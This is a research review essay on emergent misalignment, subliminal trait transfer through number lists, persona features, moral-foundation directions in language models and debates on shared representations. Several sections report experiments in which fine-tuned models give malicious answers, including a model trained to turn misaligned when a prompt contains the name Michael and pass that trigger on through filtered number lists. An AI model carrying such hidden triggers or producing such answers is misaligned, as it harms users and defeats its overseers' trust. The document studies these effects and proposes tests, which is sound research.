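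Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated ones. Researchers first saw it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning the model on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without this training, GPT-4o almost never gave malicious answers.

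In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) class the effect of the numbers as misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data. Models trained on insecure code also responded to such cues, and their rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks. But once a cue is present, the harmful answers cover many topics that were not in the training data.

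The meanings of 911, 1488 and 666 depend on notation to different degrees. 911 stands for the attacks because Americans write the month before the day, and people who counted in eights would write the same date as 11/13. 1488 has meaning only as a string of digits, and a tokenizer that makes three-digit chunks from the left splits the 88 by cutting the string into 148 and 8. 666 comes from the Bible, whose Greek text did not write the number as three sixes, so the meaning was originally attached to the quantity.

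People associate all of these numbers with evil. If training a model on them makes it recommend theft, notation can't explain why. One explanation is that the model represents devils, terrorism and fraud as similar because people treat them all as bad.

### Lists without loaded numbers

A list of numbers can also transmit a trait unrelated to what the numbers mean. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises research in which a student model acquires a trait, such as a preference for owls, from number lists written by a teacher model. This works when both start from the same base model.

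Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a copy of Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to be misaligned whenever a prompt contained the name Michael, and had it write number lists. They kept only lists of whole numbers from 1 to 999 and threw out any that contained one of 13 loaded numbers, including 88, 666 and 911.

They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining lists, mixed with lists the same teacher had written for prompts without the name. At its peak, this student gave misaligned answers to about 75% of prompts with the name Michael and almost none of the others. When the training data left out the lists for other prompts, the rate was at most about 14%, presumably because the student had nothing to contrast the Michael lists with.

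*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) suggests that such lists can transmit a trait through number frequencies, which are also enough to produce decimal spikes in embeddings. In experiments with 160-million-parameter Pythia models, the researchers replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw, preserving little more than how often the teacher chose each number. The new lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the effect for four traits.

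In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier demonstrations all fine-tuned models on answers from a model that had been prompted to be incorrect. The fine-tuned model may have copied traces of that prompt instead of responding to the meaning of 666, which is a serious alternative to the idea of a shared category of badness.

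Assembling the lists with a program instead of a model could separate the two explanations. One version would contain 666 and 911, and the other would replace them with neutral numbers at the same frequency. If only the first version led to harmful answers, the meaning of the numbers would be the likely cause.

### Villains and sarcasm

Copying is a weaker explanation when the training data consists of bad advice or bad code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score. Rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers about code, health, law or car maintenance produced misalignment well beyond those subjects in many cases. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suggest that the training draws on a representation the model already has.

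They looked for that representation in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder trained on part of the model's pretraining data. Of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, then steered the model with each. Ten of these features controlled misalignment most strongly.

The most effective feature, which the researchers call "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

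In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

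Wang and colleagues trained models on code and incorrect advice, not number lists, so their results don't show which features 666 would activate. But they suggest a more specific explanation than an abstract category of badness. In stories, the character who worships the devil also lies and steals, so these behaviors appear together in text, much as "ski" appears with "December". A model could learn this type of character without classifying any of its actions as wrong. The link would still come from people, through their storytelling conventions as much as their moral judgments.

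The features also have different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors. "Misaligned" therefore covers several kinds of behaviour that the model can produce separately.

### How far a shared direction extends

A simple model helps to show what a general direction for badness would imply. Let $v_i$ be the direction associated with misalignment in a model fine-tuned on dataset $i$, and split it into two parts:

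$$v_i = b\,u + s_i .$$

Here $u$ is a vector of length 1 that stands for badness in general, $b$ is its strength, and $s_i$ is specific to the dataset. If the specific parts all have length $s$ and are perpendicular to $u$ and to each other, then for any two datasets

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{b^2}{b^2 + s^2} .$$

The cosine is close to 1 if the shared part dominates and 0 if there is none.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured these cosines in two open models with 32 billion parameters. One of their datasets contained unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the data as code without changing its content.

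| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The first row is consistent with a strong shared part, but the other rows make it doubtful that this part is about morality. Liking bad recorder music harms nobody, yet its direction is very close to the one for dangerous medical advice. The direction for the same medical advice written as code is further away. Much of what the directions share may therefore be the conversational format. Changing only the format also reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

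An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this doubt. The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered that rate to 1.3%, but instead removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both directions represented the same badness, removing either should have lowered the rate.

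Li and colleagues also found that a question drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning if its hidden state in the original model was closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from the best layer, so the relationship for a single question is probably weaker. The relationship could still help explain why the number-trained models misbehaved only when the prompt resembled their training data.

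They take these results as evidence against the persona explanation, because models that were only prompted to act evil did not show the same pattern. But fine-tuning could strengthen a villainous persona mainly for questions similar to the training data, which would fit both their results and the steering experiments in GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues likewise found that training on code produced the most distinctive mix of active features and harmful behaviours.

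### Directions for care, fairness and loyalty

In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these five categories in 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers gave the models short scenarios about each moral foundation and, for comparison, about breaches of ordinary social norms. They computed directions by subtracting the average hidden state for one set of scenarios from the average for another. They then took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and measured where the posts fell along these directions.

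In all seven base models, posts about a foundation scored higher on its direction than the comparison posts, but the two groups overlapped heavily. If we pick one post from each group at random, the post about authority scores higher about 61% of the time in the median model, and the post about loyalty about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For each case, Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest separation among those where the difference had the expected sign, which makes a positive result more likely.

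The theory groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity, but in 12 of the 14 models fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were close together in all the models, while sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of them. These results don't fit well with the paper's general conclusion that the geometry matches human moral perception, although Yu and colleagues note that the grouping also varies between human cultures.

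### Labels from the researchers

Psychologists wrote the original scenarios and sorted them into categories. Yu and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to expand each category to about 200 scenarios, which human experts then checked. The data was therefore already divided into the five foundations before anyone examined a model's representations. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) similarly trains a probe for each of six foundations at each of 16 layers, which gives 96 directions regardless of how the model organises morality.

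Like a probe, a direction computed from averages can separate the sentences it was computed from, even if their labels are random. Testing the directions on the Reddit posts guards against this problem because Yu and colleagues did not use those posts to compute them.

The labels may also follow topics, and testing on new posts doesn't rule this out. Scenarios about care often involve injuries, and scenarios about authority often involve bosses or teachers. Someone who sorted the same sentences by setting, such as hospital, office or church, would probably also find directions that work on new posts.

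Yu and colleagues take the separation between foundations as support for pluralism, the view that morality has several dimensions, over the view that it all comes down to harm. The model of a shared direction shows why this doesn't follow. If $v_i$ now stands for the difference between foundation $i$ and neutral text, subtracting one foundation from another gives

$$v_i - v_j = (b\,u + s_i) - (b\,u + s_j) = s_i - s_j .$$

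Directions that contrast one moral foundation with another cancel whatever the foundations share, however large it is. Comparisons based on these directions therefore can't distinguish five separate moral dimensions from five topics with a strong common element of harm. A better test would measure the angles between the directions that separate each foundation from neutral text.

Features from sparse autoencoders are somewhat more independent of the theory, because the autoencoders learn them without moral labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features closest to the care direction included one for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. Some of those closest to the authority direction concerned government regulation. These features are narrower than the foundations, and many look like topics. But the researchers chose which features to examine by comparing them with the labelled directions,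 so the selection still depended on the theory.

### Steering, and what later training adds

Steering provides better evidence that the directions affect the models' answers. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the hidden states while the models answered a moral foundations questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering.

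However, the questionnaire comes from the same theory as the scenarios, and this criterion uses only the score for the target foundation. Steering towards care might make a model agree with any statement about suffering, or with more statements of every kind. The effect on a separate question about political views is more informative. Steering reproduced the finding from psychology that people who put more weight on loyalty, authority and sanctity tend to be more conservative. A general tendency to agree would not explain this, although a model could learn the link from text that mentions these values and conservatism together.

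The base models already had the directions before instruction training, so pretraining on text alone seems to be enough to produce them. Instruction training increased the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Later training also changed how much steering along the directions affects answers. The published slopes imply that steering at the strongest setting raised scores on a five-point scale by about 0.5 points in the instruction-trained Mistral and 0.03 in its base version. In the Qwen models, later training reduced the effect of steering by a factor of two to four.

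These comparisons don't isolate the effect of training on human preferences, because the instruction-trained models also learned to follow instructions, which affects how they answer a questionnaire. Testing a model just before and just after the preference stage would be more informative.

Wang and colleagues provide a closer comparison for emergent misalignment. They took a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training and fine-tuned it on the same incorrect advice. It became about as misaligned as the standard version, so emergent misalignment does not require safety training.

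### Moral judgments in different languages

If models learn their moral categories from text, their judgments might vary with the language of the prompt. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that they do. The models' judgments generally matched human judgments best when the prompt was in English. This pattern held even when the human judgments came from Chinese speakers, or when the study compared the models' judgments in each language with those of its own speakers.

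The models may apply English speakers' moral views in every language, or they may simply interpret English more accurately. Their mistakes could help decide between these explanations. A model's wrong answers in Chinese should match what English speakers say more often than chance would predict if it is applying English speakers' views, but not if it misinterprets the questions.

The models' reasoning varied less between languages than their verdicts did. In every language except Hindi, it was mainly utilitarian, or based on the consequences of actions.

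*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most tests of this kind change the language of the question and the language of the model's reasoning together. If a model gives a different verdict in Chinese, it may have read the scenario differently or reasoned about it differently. Having the model reason in English about a Chinese question, and in Chinese about an English one, would separate these two explanations.

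Both studies measure models' answers, and there is little evidence about hidden states. A model could use the same moral representation in every language but reach different verdicts because it weighs that representation differently. Researchers could test this by computing a direction for care from English scenarios and using it to steer answers in another language. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) already steers models on a Norwegian moral foundations questionnaire, so suitable materials exist. A Hindi version of the test could use both Devanagari and Latin letters to show whether the English direction's effect depends on the language or only on its script.

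## Whether findings about notation carry over to moral and social categories

If models pick up base ten and the seven-day week from text, they might pick up moral and social categories in the same way. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Language models acquire arbitrary features of notation, such as base ten, from the statistics of text.
2. Moral and social categories also shape the statistics of text.
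3. Models acquire the features that shape those statistics.
4. Moral and social categories have arbitrary parts, as notation does.
5. Models therefore acquire these categories, including their arbitrary parts.

The evidence about notation is good, at least for open models. Base ten produces spikes even in the raw frequencies of numbers, so a model needs no special mechanism to learn it.

Social categories clearly shape text too, since the positions of word vectors for occupations follow people's ideas about who does each job. The evidence for moral categories is weaker. Good versus bad was the main component of the word ratings that Kozlowski and colleagues recovered from embeddings, but people call food and weather good or bad, as well as conduct.

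Premise 3 is too strong. Fu and colleagues trained an LSTM and a Transformer on the same text, and the two models acquired different features, so we can say at most that models often acquire the features that shape text.

The word "acquire" also obscures a difference in the evidence for base ten and for moral categories. For base ten, the evidence includes visible spikes and interventions that change a model's sums. For moral categories, most interventions change answers to questionnaires that researchers built from the same categories. Showing that a model uses decimal features provides no evidence that it uses moral ones.

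### What survives a change of base

Premise 4 raises a harder problem. Seven plus five is written 12 in base ten and 14 in base eight, but the sum is the same. If $c$ converts a decimal numeral to base eight and $\oplus$ is addition in base eight, then

$$c(a) \oplus c(b) = c(a+b)$$

for every pair of numbers. Whatever changes under the conversion, such as the last digit, belongs to the notation. Whatever stays the same, such as the fact that twelve is divisible by three, belongs to the numbers. This is how we can tell that Llama's use of base ten for calendar sums is a human convention: six months after August is February in any base.

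A similar test for morality would need a conversion that changes the categories but keeps the moral content, and there is no agreement on what that would be. Replacing "murder" with a new word changes only the label. Replacing it with "killing" removes the idea that the act is wrong, and people dispute whether that idea is content or convention.

Suppose one society counts killing in a duel as murder and another does not, and researchers train a separate model on each society's writings. If the two models represent murder differently, the societies may have different conventions for the same morality, they may have different moralities, or one may be right and the other mistaken. Researchers cannot determine which by calculation. With number bases, they can change the convention while holding the content fixed, but there is no agreed way to do this with moral categories.

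This objection doesn't affect the rest of the argument. Models may well acquire human moral categories, but we can't use the findings about notation to say which parts of those categories are arbitrary.

Some social categories are closer to number bases. English uses "uncle" for relatives that Hindi separates into a father's elder brother (*tau*), his younger brother (*chacha*) and a mother's brother (*mama*). A family tree with birth dates describes all of these relatives without using either language's categories, so researchers could check whether a model's geometry matches the tree or the words. The tree does not record moral relations, such as an uncle's duties to his nephew.

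### Realism, convention and social construction

Moral realists hold that some moral content is independent of convention. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, and that tend to support one another. On this view, people can be wrong about what is good, just as they were wrong to class whales as fish. The arbitrary parts of a moral category are those that an accurate moral theory would leave out.

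David Lewis gave the standard account of convention in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a convention is a regularity in a group's behaviour that people follow because they expect others to, and prefer to follow as long as others do. A different regularity would also have worked, and everyone in the group knows all this. Driving on the right is an example. Base ten fits too, since someone who switched to base eight while everyone else kept base ten would cause confusion.

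Lewis wanted to explain language, but Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that moral duties rest on an implicit agreement. He used this to explain why people usually think the duty not to harm others is stronger than the duty to help them. On his account, rich and powerful people gain from a rule against harm but would lose from a strong duty to help, so the compromise is a strong duty not to harm and a weaker duty to help.

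On Harman's account, people could have reached a different moral agreement, but the existing one isn't arbitrary in the way base ten is, because some people would lose if it changed. If a model treats harming as much worse than failing to help, a moral realist could say it has learned a moral fact, while Harman could say it has learned the result of a bargain.

In *Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?* (2000), Sally Haslanger proposed that to be a woman is to occupy a subordinate social position because of bodily features that others take as signs of a female role in reproduction. On this view, the category is socially constructed but real, because the subordination happens. Other philosophers have objected that the definition leaves out some women, including some trans women.

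For Haslanger, changing a social category would require people to change how they treat each other, not just the words they use. Text that links women with low-paid work may accurately describe a social arrangement that is nonetheless unjust and open to change. Separating the world from convention is therefore much harder for gender than for the seasons and the calendar.

### Do models agree because they share a world?

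If very different models arrived at the same categories, that might suggest the categories are not arbitrary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

They compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many matched. For $n$ items and $k$ neighbours, the score is

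$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i \cap B_i|}{k},$$

where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two models' sets of neighbours for item $i$. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 counts as strong agreement.

They also proved that agreement would arise in an idealised world where every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one piece of text. In that world, certain networks learn embeddings whose dot products match co-occurrence, apart from a constant, as in the example of nurses and carpenters. Co-occurrence is the same for pictures and text because they match one to one, so their embeddings agree.

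If changing the number base only renamed the numbers, notation would leave no trace in a model's internal representations. Real text differs from this ideal case, most of all for social categories, which affect what people do as well as what they write.

Critics have mainly questioned the measurements. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items to choose neighbours from. For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, the score stayed stable. They conclude that text and image models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

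Some drop is expected, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together and harder to match. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes at least part of the drop to this. But pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone doesn't explain the difference.

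Researchers also dispute whether models agree on overall distances or only on close neighbours. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected the scores for chance in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), larger models still agreed more on neighbours after the correction, but the trend in overall distances largely disappeared. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove the trend because it was applied to the best-matching pair of layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they regard the question as open.

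### Or because they share text?

Models could also agree because they learn from similar text and use similar tokenizers. Fu and colleagues explain the decimal spikes this way and call the process convergent evolution, by analogy with eyes, which evolved separately in vertebrates and in animals such as squid.

Language models from different companies have very similar periods in their number embeddings. These periods reflect base ten, which is a human convention for writing numbers and not a property of quantities. Similarity among models trained on text, including in how they represent moral and social categories, therefore can't show that their shared representations reflect something beyond human practice.

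*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) offers some further support for this explanation. Words on related topics formed clear clusters in three of the four models tested, but synonyms did so in only one. We would expect this pattern if the models had mainly learned which words appear together, though the study does not settle the question.

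*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that similar architectures can also produce agreement. It compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Those scores compare overall distances, the kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found most in need of correction, so the measure may account for part of the gap.

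The best evidence for a shared world comes from data other than text. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they appear together in photographs. The result resembled both human colour perception and the arrangement of colours in language models, a similarity that a tokenizer can't explain.

The two explanations can both be true. Karkada and colleagues found that a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities from word embeddings, because places that are close together appear together more often in text. The models learn from patterns in text that reflect real geography.

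### Concepts that many minds would share

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, divides a related hypothesis into three claims: most physical systems affect distant things only through a few summary properties, people's everyday concepts pick out those properties, and many other kinds of mind would learn them too. In a gas, the standard example, collisions quickly erase the details of each molecule's motion, so any observer, human or not, has to predict the gas from quantities such as its energy and volume.

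Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world, such as two distant portions of a gas, and let $\Lambda$ be the concept, such as temperature. The conditions are

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2).$$

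Once we know the temperature, observing one portion doesn't help us predict the other, and we can work out the temperature from either portion alone. If both agents make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the second agent's concepts also account for everything the two portions have in common, then those concepts must contain the temperature. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate.

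But conventions can meet these conditions too. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be an hour of traffic in two distant towns in the same country, and let $\Lambda$ be the side of the road people drive on. We can learn the side by watching traffic in either town, and once we know it, watching one town helps us predict almost nothing about traffic in the other. By these conditions, the side of the road is as natural as temperature, although it is clearly a convention. So a moral category could meet them and still be conventional.

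The theorem also leaves out much of this kind of geometry. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) acknowledges that the theorem is better at explaining which information agents must share than how they represent it. Whether a model stores a number in base ten or base eight is a question about how information is represented.

Moral concepts are a difficult case even for supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the discussion of *The natural abstraction hypothesis implications and evidence*, Wentworth thought the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but was less certain about human values themselves because they vary so much between cultures. In the comments on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, a reader expected "trees" to be a more natural concept than "justice", which probably depends on our social instincts. The reader added that a concept can become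 natural once influential people use it, because it then helps to predict what happens elsewhere.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, defends the weaker claim that similar learners under similar pressures form similar concepts, which may diverge when conditions change. For example, image classifiers usually label the same pictures "apple" as people do, but a barely visible change to a picture of an apple can make them label it "toaster". Training them on several resolutions at once brings their concepts closer to human ones.

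### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could train models on separate bodies of text that describe the same things under different conventions. The models' representations should still agree if agreement comes from a shared world, but agreement should weaken wherever the conventions differ if it comes from shared text. Researchers could start with kinship, training one model only on English and another only on Hindi, which has separate words for maternal and paternal uncles. Each model would have its own tokenizer. If both models arranged relatives by their place in the family tree, this would support the shared-world explanation. If the English model failed to separate maternal from paternal uncles even when the context made clear which was meant, this would support the view that words shape the representations.

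For moral categories, comparing text with images won't help much. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Researchers would instead need large bodies of text from societies that had little contact with each other, and few exist. Even if models trained on such texts agreed about fairness, the cause could be a moral fact, similar human instincts or similar bargains between the strong and the weak. Such agreement could show that a category isn't peculiar to one society, but it couldn't settle whether moral realism is true.

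### What inheriting human categories would mean

Shared categories would make models easier to instruct. A request to keep a conversation confidential works only if the model's concept of confidentiality roughly matches that of the person making the request. Researchers also need human categories to label what they find inside a model. Wentworth's main reason for studying natural abstractions is that people care about things such as trees and other people, so an AI system needs similar concepts before anyone can direct it toward human goals.

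In the same way, a model can inherit distinctions that suit only one time or place. One example, from the comments on Wentworth's post, is American law, which once gave landowners control of everything above their land. This caused little trouble until aeroplanes arrived and the law had to change. A model trained only on earlier legal texts could learn the old category without any sign that it would fail.

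Larger models won't necessarily fix this. Huh and colleagues expect them to exaggerate biases less but reflect the biases in their data more accurately. But learning one convention doesn't confine a model to it, as the puzzles in other number bases show. People can ask a model to apply another society's rules, provided they notice that its default is only one option.

The stakes are higher if people rely on a model's own idea of goodness. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses the view that Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 learned a general concept of good. If that concept is natural, giving such a system more responsibility is safer. If it matches ours only in ordinary cases, strong optimisation could produce cases where the two differ, as the altered pictures do with apples and toasters. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can already change behaviour across many topics.

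Finding a human category inside a model would not show how the model reasons. Llama does calendar sums by adding in base ten, even though it represents the months as a circle that looks suited to the task. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that models with similar representations can reason differently, and that their representations were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

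A direction for care could be just as misleading if it only marks a story's topic. Researchers could test this by patching the part of a hidden state that represents care in a hospital story into a question about a loan. If the model reasons with a general category of care, its verdict on the loan should change, while patching in only the hospital setting should make little difference.
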